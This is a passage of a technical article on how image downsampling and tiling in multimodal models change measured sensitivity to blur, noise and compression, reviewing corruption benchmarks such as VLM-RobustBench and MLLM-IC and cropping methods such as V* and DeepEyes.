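Averaging pixels during downsampling cancels part of the noise. If every pixel has independent noise with standard deviation σ, the mean of a k by k block has noise with standard deviation σ/k. Other filters multiply σ by the sum of the squared weights along one row. For a fourfold reduction in width and height, that sum is 0.25 for a box filter, 0.20 for bicubic with antialiasing, 0.5 for bilinear without it and 1 for nearest neighbour. The choice of filter can therefore change the noise in the resized image by a factor of five.

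JPEG compression works on blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, which become 8/k pixels wide when the image is shrunk by a factor of k. It discards mainly the finest detail in each block, much of which shrinking would remove anyway. Errors in a block's overall brightness or colour remain after shrinking, because all its pixels share them.

Suppose an image 1,344 pixels wide has a blur of 2.5 pixels and noise of 0.10, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. One model receives the image at full size, and another receives it shrunk fourfold to 336 pixels with a box filter. The table shows the two corruptions separately because a blur applied after the noise would smooth the noise too.

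| In received pixels | Full size | 336 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| The added blur | 2.5 | 0.63 |
| Blur from the resize | none | 0.5 |
| Total blur | 2.5 | 0.80 |
| Noise | 0.10 | 0.025 |
| Width of a JPEG block | 8 | 2 |

A tiling model receives a corrupted image at both full and reduced resolution. InternVL 1.5 cuts a square image into nine tiles at full resolution and adds an overview shrunk threefold, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 in the tiles falls to about 0.03 in the overview.

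Downsampling reduces some corruptions less than this arithmetic suggests. Camera software often smooths noise into blotches several pixels wide, and averaging removes less of this noise. Impulse noise turns random pixels black or white, and averaging smooths the specks but leaves the picture with less contrast. Fog and changes in brightness cover large areas, so resizing barely affects them.

### A larger drop for the sharper input

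The blur weakens fine detail more than coarse detail. A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of s pixels multiplies the contrast of stripes with a period of p pixels by exp(−2π²s²/p²). The table shows the result for the 2.5-pixel blur, with a capital E again approximated as five equal bands.

| Height of the E in the original | Stripe period | Contrast left after the blur | Height of the E at 336 pixels |
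|---|---|---|---|
| 15 pixels | 6 pixels | 3% | 3.8 pixels |
| 30 pixels | 12 pixels | 42% | 7.5 pixels |
| 60 pixels | 24 pixels | 81% | 15 pixels |

As with the street sign, the blur causes a large drop on 15-pixel letters for the high-resolution model and almost none for the other, which receives bars already below the sampling limit. For letters of 30 pixels or more, the blur can lower both models' performance, and the difference between their drops should narrow.

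In this example, a high-resolution model receives four times as much noise per pixel as the low-resolution model. But it also has sixteen times as many pixels, and its network could average them as the resize does. The full-size image contains at least as much information as the small one, because the small one can be computed from it. An ideal high-resolution model might therefore show a larger drop in accuracy, but it would never be less accurate than the low-resolution model on the same corrupted image. If a real high-resolution model is less accurate, the cause is its network or its training.

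### Severities fixed in pixels

Benchmarks that follow ImageNet-C often define severity by fixed numbers, whatever the size of the image. With the same 2.5-pixel blur and noise of 0.10, a model that receives every image at 336 pixels gets very different inputs:

| Width of the original | Added blur, in received pixels | Received noise |
|---|---|---|
| 336 pixels | 2.5 | 0.10 |
| 1,344 pixels | 0.63 | 0.025 |
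| 4,000 pixels | 0.21 | 0.008 |

Shrinking a noisy image can remove much of its noise. *Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile* (2025), a robustness study of multimodal models, uses shot noise that imitates the random arrival of photons, with 60 photons at full brightness for severity 1 and 3 for severity 5. For mid-grey, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.09 at severity 1 and 0.41 at severity 5, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. If a model shrinks the image fourfold in width and height, the severity 5 noise falls to about 0.10, close to severity 1 noise in an image that the model does not shrink.

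A sensor with twice as many pixels per side records the same camera shake as a blur twice as wide in pixels, but resizing both photos to 336 pixels makes the blurs equally wide. A simulated blur with a fixed width in pixels therefore represents a weaker shake in a larger photo. Defining blur as a share of the image's width would avoid this.

*When Does Contrastive Visual Representation Learning Work?* (2021) resized all its images to the same size before degrading them, because shrinking by a constant factor affects larger images less. *Explaining V1 Properties with a Biologically Constrained Deep Learning Architecture* (2023) tested networks with 64-pixel inputs on a small-image version of ImageNet-C, because shrinking the standard images could have altered the corruptions.

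### Corrupted images stored at 224 pixels

ImageNet-C has the opposite problem for modern encoders, because its standard images are only 224 pixels on a side. Hendrycks and Dietterich also released other sizes, including a 64-pixel edition and a larger one for the Inception classifier. They saved the images as lightly compressed JPEGs, so even the images with added noise contain some compression error.

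Enlarging a stored image also enlarges its corruption. If a 224-pixel image is resized to 448 pixels, the size of an InternVL tile, a 2-pixel blur becomes 4 pixels wide and an 8-pixel JPEG block becomes 16. Each grain of noise spreads over about two pixels in each direction, so neighbouring pixels share it and averaging them removes little of it. The same image would grow to 1,008 pixels, and its blur to 9, under the minimum image size that VLMEvalKit sets for Qwen models.

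The resolution of the stored images affects scores even when the model stays the same. *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* (2019) tested image classifiers on the 224- and 299-pixel versions of ImageNet-C, resizing both to the size used in training. The table gives corruption error on a scale where AlexNet scores 100 and lower is better.

| Classifier | 224-pixel files | 299-pixel files |
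|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-L2 | 47.5 | 42.5 |
| EfficientNet-L2 with Noisy Student training | 30.0 | 28.3 |

The first model's error was 5 points (about a tenth) lower on the larger files. These files contain 78% more pixels, and a corruption of the same width in pixels would cover a smaller share of the picture. The experiment does not separate the effect of the extra pixels from the effect of the relatively smaller corruption.

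A larger input size can make a model less robust to corruption. In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (2021), a large Vision Transformer had a corruption error of 33.8 on ImageNet-C, which rose to 36.8 in its 448-pixel version. The 448-pixel version did better on three other robustness tests, which use unusual photos, artwork and sketches without added corruption. Enlarged corruptions could explain this pattern, as could a mismatch between the enlarged test images and the sharp training images, but the paper tests neither explanation.

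### Blurring cell images before and after shrinking

A study of cell images offers a direct test of the s/k rule for blur. In *Revisiting the Role of Foundation Models in Cell-Level Histopathological Image Analysis*, Kagiyama, Nagasaka and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to identify cell types in 40-by-40-pixel images of tissue from 303 patients with colorectal cancer. They blurred the images either before shrinking them, as an out-of-focus microscope would, or afterwards.

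To match the two, they scaled the earlier blur by

σ_pre = σ × S₀/S

where σ is the blur on the small image, S₀ is the original size and S is 40 pixels. The ratio S₀/S is the shrink factor k, so this is the s/k rule in reverse.

The table gives the macro-F1 score, which accounts for both missed cells and false identifications and weights all cell types equally. A perfect score is 1. CustomViT is a small Vision Transformer built for 40-pixel images, UNI is a large pathology model with its last layers retrained, and ResNet is an older type of network.

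| Blur on the 40-pixel image | CustomViT, before / after | UNI, before / after | ResNet, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.917 | 0.780 | 0.554 |
| 0.4 pixels | 0.906 / 0.913 | 0.766 / 0.779 | 0.548 / 0.552 |
| 0.8 pixels | 0.839 / 0.843 | 0.676 / 0.673 | 0.527 / 0.528 |
| 1.6 pixels | 0.580 / 0.598 | 0.469 / 0.465 | 0.435 / 0.445 |

Scores never differed by more than 0.02 between blurring before and after shrinking the image, although the strongest blur lowered CustomViT's score by more than 0.3. At 0.4 pixels, blurring before shrinking lowered all three models' scores slightly more. A blur much narrower than a pixel has almost no effect on the shrunken image, whereas the matching blur on the original spreads over several pixels. At 0.1 pixels, blurring after shrinking did not change any of the three scores.

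Kagiyama and colleagues conclude that it matters little whether blur is applied before or after shrinking, once its scale is matched. The order matters a great deal when the scale is not matched. For example, if the original images were 160 pixels wide, a blur of 1.6 pixels before shrinking would equal 0.4 pixels afterwards and lower CustomViT's score by about 0.01. Applying the same 1.6-pixel blur after shrinking lowered the score by 0.32.

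The matching rule comes from the geometry of resizing, so it should also hold for multimodal models that shrink images with antialiasing. The drops will probably differ in size for those models, because the study tested classifiers trained on one narrow task. It didn't test noise or compression.

### Multimodal models

A direct test would use one multimodal model with an adjustable pixel limit and apply each corruption at several input sizes, both before and after resizing. No published study appears to have done this. Res-Bench (Li et al.) varies only resolution and treats corruption as a separate branch of robustness research.

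The closest evidence compares different models. In *Demystifying the Visual Quality Paradox in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Xing, Guo and colleagues (2025) corrupted the images of several benchmarks and tested a fixed-resolution model, a tiling model (LLaVA-1.6, also called LLaVA-NeXT) and a native-resolution model. The table gives accuracy on clean TextVQA images and the change under each corruption, in percentage points.

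| Images | LLaVA-1.5-7B (fixed) | LLaVA-1.6-7B (tiled) | Qwen2.5-VL-3B (native) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 58.18 | 63.80 | 77.89 |
| Gaussian noise | −1.65 | −4.71 | −12.39 |
| Defocus blur | −4.05 | −12.26 | −23.71 |
| Motion blur | −3.85 | −8.67 | −16.50 |
| Snow | −4.94 | −8.41 | −13.28 |
| Fog | −1.05 | −1.15 | −4.20 |

Designs that can receive more detail show larger drops under noise and blur, as expected from the arithmetic. Fog serves as a rough control because resizing hardly changes it. LLaVA-1.6 lost about as much as LLaVA-1.5 under fog but about three times as much under noise and defocus blur. Qwen2.5-VL lost four times as much as LLaVA-1.5 even under fog, so something other than input detail must explain part of its larger drops. The three models also differ in training, and Qwen2.5-VL has a starting score almost 20 points higher, so its score can fall further.

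All three models scored between 51% and 55% under defocus blur, with LLaVA-1.6 below LLaVA-1.5. Lost detail alone cannot explain that reversal, because LLaVA-1.6 receives an overview at LLaVA-1.5's resolution as well as the larger tiles.

Xing and colleagues also cleaned the corrupted images with a restoration network before giving them to the models. Removing noise raised Qwen2.5-VL's TextVQA accuracy by 3.8 points but lowered both LLaVA models' accuracy by 0.4 points. The LLaVA-1.5 result is consistent with shrinking having already removed most of the noise, but it is less clear why LLaVA-1.6 did not benefit. Restoring images with defocus blur changed every score by less than half a point.

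The noise pattern does not hold on every benchmark. On the perception part of MME, where all three models score about 1,500 points on clean images, noise lowered the score of LLaVA-1.5 by 79 points, LLaVA-1.6 by 33 and Qwen2.5-VL by 85. The losses from defocus blur again followed the predicted order, at 74, 99 and 169 points respectively.

Other results fit the prediction for blur but don't isolate the effect of resolution. In a font-recognition test in *Reading ≠ Seeing* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash had the highest score on clean images, 66.7%, but blur reduced it to 49.4%. Qwen3-VL-8B scored between 46% and 53% in all conditions. *Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models* (2025) found that a 448-pixel InternViT encoder responded more strongly to changes in blur than the other encoders it compared, but these encoders differ in more than input size.

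*Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (Erol, 2026) tested the opposite expectation, that flexible resolution might partly compensate for blur. It blurred 100 images on which both Qwen2.5-VL-7B and the much smaller SmolVLM2-500M had answered correctly, and each model lost 3 points. The blur had a nominal width of 2 pixels, but cutting it off at a window of 5 by 5 pixels reduced its actual width to about 1.3. The test could not reveal much because the blur was so mild and the images so few. Storing Qwen2.5-VL-7B's weights at lower precision also accounted for a 3-point difference, as large as the blur's effect.

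### Documents and compression

Studies of documents often apply blur and low resolution separately. *Seeing vs. Counting* (2026) tested four models on 170 questions about diagrams. Three gained or lost at most six correct answers under any change. The weakest fell from 139 correct answers to 125 with a 3-pixel blur and to 130 at half resolution, but only the drop from blur was statistically significant. Since halving an image's resolution also halves its blur in pixels, testing the two together would have shown whether their effects add up.

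*Can OCR-VLMs Read Devanagari?* (2026) tested text-reading models on Devanagari, the script used for Hindi. Noise hardly affected DeepSeek-OCR, whose character error rate was 3.6% on clean pages and 3.4% with noise, but the rate rose to 52% at low resolution and 112% with blur. The rate can exceed 100% because a model can add text that is not on the page. The model produced runaway output on about 2 to 3% of the pages, which caused most of the error. The median page had an error rate of about 1.5%, so the averages reflect occasional breakdowns more than a general failure to read blurred text.

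Low resolution and compression often occur together in real scans. *When Harness Beats Scale, and When Reading Beats Both* (2026) converted clean documents into grey JPEG pages at 72 pixels per inch and added a stamp. A pipeline that used a multimodal model to read the pages scored 0.825 on the originals and 0.756 on the converted versions. On real scans of similar resolution, the same model got only 17.6% of the answers right. Those scans were dirtier and came from longer documents, so resolution and compression explain only part of the low score. In *Hawkeye*, Tang and Shin (2026) collected 8,398 samples of blurred or low-resolution text from real video instead of simulating it. Their specially trained model beat much larger ones on text of 20 pixels or less, which suggests that the larger models had not used all the information in the images.

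Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *When MLLMs Meet Compression Distortion*, found that compression harms counting more than reading large print or recognising a scene. They tested LLaVA-1.5 at 336 pixels and two models with higher-resolution inputs, but did not vary resolution within a model.

Even compression that people can hardly see can change a benchmark's results. *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile* (2025) compared nine models on test images saved at JPEG quality settings of 70, 80 and 90 and at the default setting. The models' ranking shifted markedly on a test with questions about small markers drawn on the images, but only one pair of models changed places on MME. On the first test, researchers could mistake the effect of compression settings for a difference between models.

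## How much measured corruption sensitivity comes from preprocessing

No corruption benchmark appears to separate the effect of preprocessing from that of the network. But Saxena and colleagues' VLM-RobustBench describes its corruptions in enough detail to check some of the performance drops against how each model's preprocessing would change the image.

### Results of VLM-RobustBench

The benchmark has 49 types of image change. It applies 42 of them at low, middle and high severity and the other seven, such as turning the picture upside down, in a single form, which gives 133 settings. In March 2026, Saxena and colleagues tested 11 open models from four families on 869 questions from MMBench and 532 from MMMU-Pro, a fifth of each benchmark. Their main results come from the nine models that answer directly. The other two reason at length first. In a newer version, they cover 15 models, including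 OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, and report the same largest drops.

The table gives the average drop in MMBench accuracy for each family, in percentage points. Severity is high except where marked.

| Corruption | Qwen3-VL | InternVL3.5 | Gemma 3 | Molmo2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Upsample" (sixfold enlargement) | 28.7 | 30.6 | 32.1 | 33.5 |
| Elastic transform (warps the picture) | 25.3 | 26.3 | 23.5 | 24.7 |
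| Zoom blur | 10.9 | 13.4 | 13.3 | 9.7 |
| Solarize (inverts bright tones) | 9.0 | 12.9 | 10.1 | 8.5 |
| Pixelation | 6.1 | 13.0 | 11.4 | 8.3 |
| Shot noise | 5.1 | 12.4 | 12.9 | 5.6 |
| Downsample | 4.9 | 9.7 | 8.8 | 6.7 |
| Glass blur, low severity | 7.0 | 9.8 | 10.7 | 6.9 |
| Glass blur, high severity | 4.1 | 7.1 | 5.5 | 6.1 |

JPEG compression at quality 20, the strongest setting in the test, lowered Qwen3-VL's score by only 0.3 points. Low-severity glass blur, which shuffles neighbouring pixels and smooths the result slightly, lowered the nine models' scores by about 8 points on average. "Upsample" lowered each model's score by between 26 and 34 points. Saxena and colleagues conclude that how damaged an image looks to a person is a poor predictor of how hard it is for a model.

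Part of this mismatch comes from how the benchmark sets severities. With pixel values running from 0 (black) to 1 (white), shot noise on mid-grey has a standard deviation of √(0.5/n), where n is the number of photons at full brightness. If the benchmark's shot noise setting is n, as in ImageNet-C, the low setting of 25 gives a standard deviation of 0.14 and the high setting of 5 gives 0.32. Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of only 0.10 at its high setting, so "low" shot noise is stronger than "high" Gaussian noise.

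Higher severity also did not always make a given corruption harder. In 30% of cases on MMBench and 56% on MMMU-Pro, accuracy fell less at a higher severity than at a lower one for at least one step. These figures include reversals caused by a single question, so many of the reversals on MMMU-Pro, where most drops are small, may be due to chance.

### The "upsample" puzzle

Saxena and colleagues suggest that resampling and warping cause the largest drops because they disturb the local patterns that a Vision Transformer has learned to detect in image patches, whereas noise, compression and brightness changes leave local shapes in place.

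Enlargement is a good test of this explanation because some models' preprocessing should undo it. The table shows what the usual resizing rules of three of the families would do to a 640 by 480 pixel photo.

| Model family | Photo at original size becomes | Photo enlarged sixfold becomes | MMBench drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 896 × 896 | 896 × 896 | 32.1 |
| InternVL3.5 | 1792 × 1344, in 12 tiles | 1792 × 1344, in 12 tiles | 29.4 to 31.6 |
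| Qwen3-VL | 640 × 480 | 3840 × 2880, or the pixel limit | 26.3 to 30.2 |

Enlarging an image and shrinking it again softens it slightly but should not cause aliasing, because the enlarged copy contains no detail fine enough to alias. Gemma 3 should therefore receive almost the same pixels either way, yet it lost 32.1 points. Disturbed patches cannot explain a drop this large when the patches barely change. Qwen3-VL, the only one of the three models whose input would grow, lost the least.

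Missing content could explain it. Functions that alter test images often return a picture of the original size. If "upsample" enlarges the image and then crops it back to that size, the model sees only a small part of the scene:

| Enlargement | Share of the picture left after such a crop | Qwen3-VL | InternVL3.5 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 44% | 2.3 | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| 3 times | 11% | 13.1 | 17.6 | 15.2 |
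| 6 times | 3% | 28.7 | 30.6 | 32.1 |

The drops grow steeply with the enlargement factor and are similar in all three families. With enlargement alone, Gemma 3 would receive nearly the same input in all three rows, so its accuracy should hardly change.

The results on MMMU-Pro also suggest that content is missing. "Upsample" lowered Gemma 3's score by 9.9 points, and removing the image lowered it by 10.8. If "Upsample" only softened the picture slightly, its drop should be much smaller than the drop with no picture. Longer reasoning did not help either. On MMBench, the two Qwen3-VL models that reason before answering lost 29.5 and 30.8 points, compared with 26.3 and 30.2 for the same-size versions that answer directly.

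If "upsample" instead shrinks the image and then enlarges it back to its original size, it would remove about as much detail as the benchmark's "downsample", which reduces each side to 15% of its length and lowers scores by only 5 to 10 points.

The paper does not state whether the operation crops. It describes the operation only by its scale factors and the word "interpolation", and the code that Saxena and colleagues promised does not appear to be public, so cropping remains an inference.

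Other tests of enlargement alone show milder but mixed effects. In Schild and de Melo's tests, most models kept at least three quarters of their correct answers, but Qwen3-VL-8B kept only 68%. Qwen3-VL-8B lost a third of its accuracy under "upsample", so image size might account for much of the drop even without a crop. This explanation would not work for Gemma 3.

This uncertainty affects the paper's main conclusion, that models are spatially fragile. On MMBench, 58 combinations of a model and a setting produced a drop of more than 10 points, and 38 of them (65.5%) involved spatial or resampling changes. "Upsample" accounts for 18 of those 38, including every drop of this size at middle severity. Without it, the spatial share would be 20 of 40, or 50%. If "upsample" does crop, those 18 cases show only that models cannot answer questions about things missing from the picture.

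### Evidence of weaknesses in the network

Glass blur fits the patch explanation better. Ordinary Gaussian blur of about the same width is not among the five most harmful low-severity corruptions for any model, so most of the harm from glass blur must come from the shuffled pixels. Stronger glass blur also did less harm. Qwen3-VL lost 7.0 points at low severity, 5.6 at middle and 4.1 at high. The only change the paper lists between severities is the width of the smoothing, so the extra smoothing may hide the shuffled pixels.

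Preprocessing probably contributed little to this drop. Shrinking an image several times over would average away most of the shuffling, so such a large drop suggests that many MMBench images reached the models at their stored size or larger.

Comparing pixelation with downsampling also suggests that the sensitivity comes from the network. At high severity, pixelation keeps one value for every 25 pixels and downsampling one for every 44. Pixelation preserves more of the picture, but it did more harm in all four families. It leaves hard-edged squares, whereas a small image usually becomes smooth when software enlarges it. The false edges apparently reduce performance more than the loss of detail does.

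Changing how a model produces its answer can also improve robustness, without replacing the image. Qiu, Kan and He (2026), in *Revisiting Visual Corruptions in LVLMs*, sort corruptions by whether they mainly disturb shape or texture. Their method creates altered views of the image that exaggerate these disturbances and uses them to correct the model's predictions. It needs no further training and improved robustness in several models. If the gain reflects better use of the image, preprocessing had kept enough information to recover some of the lost accuracy.

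Other drops in VLM-RobustBench may come from the scoring. MMBench scores fell by 10.3 points with vertical flips, 10.1 with colour inversion and 6.9 with horizontal flips. Saxena and colleagues interpret the drop from vertical flips as a sign that models rely on objects being upright. But a horizontal flip swaps left and right, and inversion turns a white car black, while the benchmark still scores answers against the original image. A model that correctly describes the altered image can therefore lose points.

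### Why model families differ

Gemma 3 and InternVL3.5 lost more than twice as much performance to shot noise as Qwen3-VL and Molmo2, and they also lost the most to pixelation and downsampling. The way they resize images could contribute to this. Qwen3-VL keeps a 640 by 480 photo at its original size, but InternVL3.5 enlarges it 2.8 times in each direction, and Gemma 3 enlarges it 1.4 times in width and 1.9 times in height. Enlargement spreads each grain of noise over several pixels, which may make it look more like a real object.

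If enlarged grains were the cause, the families should differ less under corruptions that resizing hardly changes. Solarizing fits this prediction, since Gemma 3 lost 10.1 points and Qwen3-VL lost 9.0. Darkening does not fit it, because at high severity it turned 6.6% of Gemma 3's answers from right to wrong but only about 3% of Qwen3-VL's. Enlargement cannot have caused this gap, which is again twofold, so Gemma 3 may be less robust in general.

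The families also use different encoders and training data, and either difference could produce the same split. Model size seems to matter less, at least for pixelation, which lowered the scores of the InternVL3.5 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters by 13.0, 12.7 and 13.2 points. The results include only one Gemma 3 model, so they provide little evidence about fixed-resolution models as a group.

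A Qwen model comes out worse in a comparison where the two models differ more in input detail. *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models Against Image Corruptions* (Qiu, Kan and colleagues, 2025) introduced MLLM-IC, a benchmark with 40 corruption types and 34 abilities. The table compares the fixed-resolution LLaVA-1.5 with the native-resolution Qwen2.5-VL on a smaller version of the benchmark with 50 questions per ability.

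| Images | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 66.6 | 78.7 |
| Blur | −8.5 | −13.4 |
| Compression | −7.4 | −13.0 |
| Noise | −6.4 | −11.8 |
| Weather | −2.7 | −3.5 |
| Occlusion | −2.0 | −3.2 |
| Colour changes | −1.7 | −1.6 |
| Geometric changes | −1.2 | −1.5 |

Qwen2.5-VL's score fell much more than LLaVA-1.5's under blur, compression and noise, which damage fine detail, and about as much under colour and geometric changes. The scaling arithmetic in the previous section predicts this pattern, and Xing and colleagues found a similar one for blur. Qwen2.5-VL's larger drop under occlusion does not fit the prediction, since resizing leaves a covered region covered. Qwen2.5-VL still scored higher under every corruption, so its larger drops are no reason to prefer LLaVA-1.5.

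MLLM-IC also reverses the order of difficulty in VLM-RobustBench. Across its 11 models, compression lowered scores by an average of 8.8 points, the second-largest loss of any group, while geometric changes lowered them by 1.1, the smallest. The two benchmarks include different operations in these groups, and MLLM-IC makes some corruptions so severe that people can barely recognise the image. A claim that models tolerate compression but not geometric change therefore depends heavily on the operations and severities chosen.

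### Whether flexible resolution protects against blur

Erol tested whether flexible resolution protects against blur and found the same 3-point loss for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and SmolVLM2-500M, but this result does not rule out a benefit. Each model failed on three blurred images that the other got right. Even if one model had had no such failures, the other would have needed at least six for the difference to be significant.

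The choice of images also affects the result. Erol selected only images on which both models had answered correctly, so any change could only lower their scores. The main test ran Qwen2.5-VL-7B with reduced-precision weights. A higher-precision version, which was not used to choose the images, got three of the same 100 wrong without blur, and its score stayed at 97% with blur. Erol takes this as a sign that reduced precision makes a model more sensitive to blur, but the selection of images could explain the difference.

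A higher-precision version of the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B fell from 81% to 77%. It has the same flexible input design as the 7B model, so any difference between the two must come from something other than that design, or from chance. Erol also notes that Qwen2.5-VL-7B and SmolVLM2 differ in size, precision and architecture.

### What benchmarks report about image size

Readers could correct for some of these effects if benchmarks published the sizes of the images before and after preprocessing. VLM-RobustBench gives its random seeds, prompts and corruption parameters. Saxena and colleagues also acknowledge that the resizing method can materially affect a model's performance, but their paper gives neither the original image sizes nor the sizes the models received.

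This matters because the benchmark defines the severity of several corruptions in pixels, including Gaussian blur, borders and added text, but defines the central occlusion as a share of the image.

The appendix to *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models Against Image Corruptions* lists each model's version and reports that all of them ran with their officially recommended settings, but it does not give image sizes or pixel limits. For Qwen2.5-VL, "recommended" could mean the default token limit or the much lower one that Qwen suggests for saving memory. How much of a large image's blur or noise reaches the encoder could differ greatly between the two.

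*R-Bench* (2024) compares a model's answers on a reference image and a distorted copy, and aims to cover the whole chain of real-world degradation. This comparison controls for question difficulty, but it does not isolate the network's sensitivity to distortion, because the model's software processes both images before they reach the encoder.

The choice of questions can also hide the effect of preprocessing. According to *Benchmarking Corruption Robustness of LVLMs* (2025), most samples in corruption test sets barely distinguish between models. In an extreme case from VLM-RobustBench, Qwen3-VL-4B, which hardly needs the images on MMMU-Pro, scored higher on that benchmark with corrupted images than with clean ones in 74% of the settings.

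### A test that would separate the causes

Running one model at several input sizes, the direct test outlined in the previous section, would keep the training, encoder and model size the same.

For example, Qwen3-VL could process square photos at 1,344 or 672 pixels per side. Both sizes are multiples of 32, so rounding would not change them. The table lists five versions of each photo and does not account for the slight blur that resizing adds.

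| Version | Steps | Blur in received pixels | Visual tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | blur by 4 pixels | 4 | 1,764 |
| B | blur by 4 pixels, shrink to 672 | 2 | 441 |
| C | shrink to 672, blur by 2 pixels | 2 | 441 |
| D | shrink to 672, blur by 4 pixels | 4 | 441 |
| E | shrink to 672, blur by 2 pixels, enlarge to 1,344 | 4 | 1,764 |

Each version needs a clean counterpart that goes through the same resizing without the blur. The drop for a version is then

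D = accuracy on the clean counterpart − accuracy on the blurred version.

D_A − D_B shows how much the smaller input changes the measured effect of the same blurred file. It can be positive because shrinking can hide the effect of a blur, as with the street sign. The contribution of preprocessing is therefore not a simple percentage of the total drop.

If the order of blurring and shrinking matters only through scale, as Kagiyama and colleagues found for classifiers of cell images, versions B and C should give nearly equal results. Versions C and E contain almost the same information but use different numbers of tokens, so any difference in their results would come from how the network handles the larger input. Versions A and D have the same blur in received pixels, but D's blur covers twice as large a share of the picture. Matching severity only in received pixels would miss that difference,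 so a benchmark should also report the received image size.

The same design would work for noise, with the noise strength adjusted for the resizing filter. A simpler check for "upsample" would be to run Gemma 3 on whole enlarged images and then on central crops. If performance drops sharply only on the crops, the cause is missing content.

Detecting small differences would require many questions. If corruption changes 10% of answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right, the standard error of an accuracy drop measured on N questions is about √(0.10/N), or 1.1 points for the 869 MMBench questions in VLM-RobustBench. If the errors in two drops are independent, the 95% margin for the difference between them is about 3 points. Reducing that margin to 1 point would take about 7,700 questions. The test should also include a run with each photo shifted by a pixel or two, to measure how many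 answers change without any real loss of image quality.

Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) used part of such a design in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*. They first removed questions that any of their four models could answer from a blank white image. For each model, they kept the images whose subject it could identify, which meant accepting the correct name and rejecting three wrong ones. They degraded these images in four steps and stopped when the model no longer accepted the correct name.

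| Level | Blur (standard deviation, pixels) | Noise (on a scale of 0 to 255) | JPEG quality | Size before enlarging again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 25 | 60 | 75% |
| 2 | 3.5 | 35 | 45 | 60% |
| 3 | 4.5 | 45 | 35 | 50% |
| 4 | 5.5 | 60 | 25 | 40% |

After each step, they resized the image back to the model's input size, so shrinking it did not reduce the number of tokens the network received. The comparison is also within one model and one image, so differences in training cannot explain why the model stops recognising the subject.

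But every level combines all four corruptions, and Vo and colleagues did not vary the input size or the order of the steps, so their test cannot measure how much preprocessing contributes. Because the test stops at the first failure, a model can also fail by chance at any level. If a model had an independent 5% chance of rejecting the correct name at each level for reasons unrelated to image quality, it would do so at least once in four levels for 19% of images.

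Vo and colleagues also trained a small classifier to tell these degraded images from clean ones whose subject the model had never recognised. Using the model's internal values at the last image token, the classifier scored 97.0 on a measure where random guessing scores 31.4. They take this as evidence that those values reflect the point at which recognition fails. However, only the first group of images was degraded, so the classifier may have learned only to detect blur and noise. Adding degraded images that the model still recognised would separate these explanations.

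## Cropping and zooming to recover small details

Users can avoid much of the loss from shrinking by cropping the relevant region from the original file and sending it as a separate image. In the 8000 by 6000 drone photo, a crop of 1000 by 750 pixels around the car fits within the limits of newer Claude models, so the car stays 20 pixels wide instead of shrinking to 5.5. The crop takes 972 tokens, compared with 4,740 for the whole photo.

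### What a crop adds

As the image pairs built by Cakiroglu and colleagues showed, longer reasoning cannot recover what shrinking has removed. The same limit applies when only part of the evidence is lost. Let Y be the fact a question asks about, X the original file and R(X) the image the model receives. Anything computed from R(X) alone, written f(R(X)), satisfies

I(Y; f(R(X))) ≤ I(Y; R(X))

where I measures how much information one quantity carries about another. Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026), in *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe*, use this rule to show that enlarging the received image or drawing a grid on it adds no information about the objects in it. A crop from the original depends on X directly, so the limit does not apply to it.

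Enlargement can still help a model use the information it already has. *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?* studies three open models that received images with about 17 times fewer pixels than the originals. It examines the errors that disappeared when the model also received a crop of the right region from the original image. Enlarging that region of the shrunken image instead also fixed 47 to 73% of these errors, depending on the benchmark, while enlarging a random region fixed only 1 to 3%.

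Correcting the errors required new pixels from the original image in 23% of cases on V*, a benchmark of small details in large photos, and in 50% on TextVQA. When the first image was shrunk less, to a quarter of the original's pixels, the shares fell to 12% and 23%. These figures apply only when the right region is already known. When the models drew their own boxes on the most heavily shrunken images, the boxes covered the target for only 19 to 62% of questions.

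### Ways to find the region

*V** (Wu and Xie, 2023) builds a guided search around a model with 224-pixel inputs. The model first lists the objects it needs but cannot see clearly, and a second model looks for each one in the whole image. If that fails, the second model estimates where the object is likely to be, divides the image into quarters and searches the most promising quarter first. It repeats this until it finds the object or the pieces become too small.

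On the 191 questions of V*, the system scored 75.4%, compared with 45.0% for a similar model without the search and 55.0% for GPT-4V. The search took 6 seconds per object on average. Wu and Xie note that the search can fail when an object lies on the border between two pieces.

*Divide, Conquer and Combine*, by Wang, Ding and colleagues, introduced HR-Bench, a benchmark with images about 8,000 pixels wide, and a method called DC2. The method repeatedly splits an image into quarters until the pieces match the encoder's input size, merges similar pieces and has the model describe each one. The model then answers with the help of the relevant descriptions. DC2 needs no training and raised HR-Bench scores by about 6% in relative terms. However, a description can omit the detail needed to answer a question.

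A model's attention can also show where to crop. *MLLMs Know Where to Look* (Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues, 2025) measures how strongly a model attends to each region of an image when it answers a question, and divides this by its attention to the same region when it writes a general description. The ratio highlights regions that matter to the question. Models attended to the right region about as strongly when they answered wrongly as when they answered correctly, which suggests that they often found a detail but could not make it out.

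Adding a crop of the highlighted region raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on V* from 42.4% to 62.3% and added about a second of computation. The method selects only one region, so it helps less with counting or with relations between distant objects. It also requires access to the model's internal values, which commercial services do not provide.

### Models trained to crop

In *DeepEyes*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to crop images while it reasons. The model writes the coordinates of a region, software cuts that region from the original image, and the model continues with the crop added to its input. It can do this several times before answering. They used reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct answers and proper formatting and a bonus when the model cropped at least once and answered correctly. Accuracy rose from 71.2% to 90.1% on V* and from 65.3% to 72.6%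 on the 8K version of HR-Bench.

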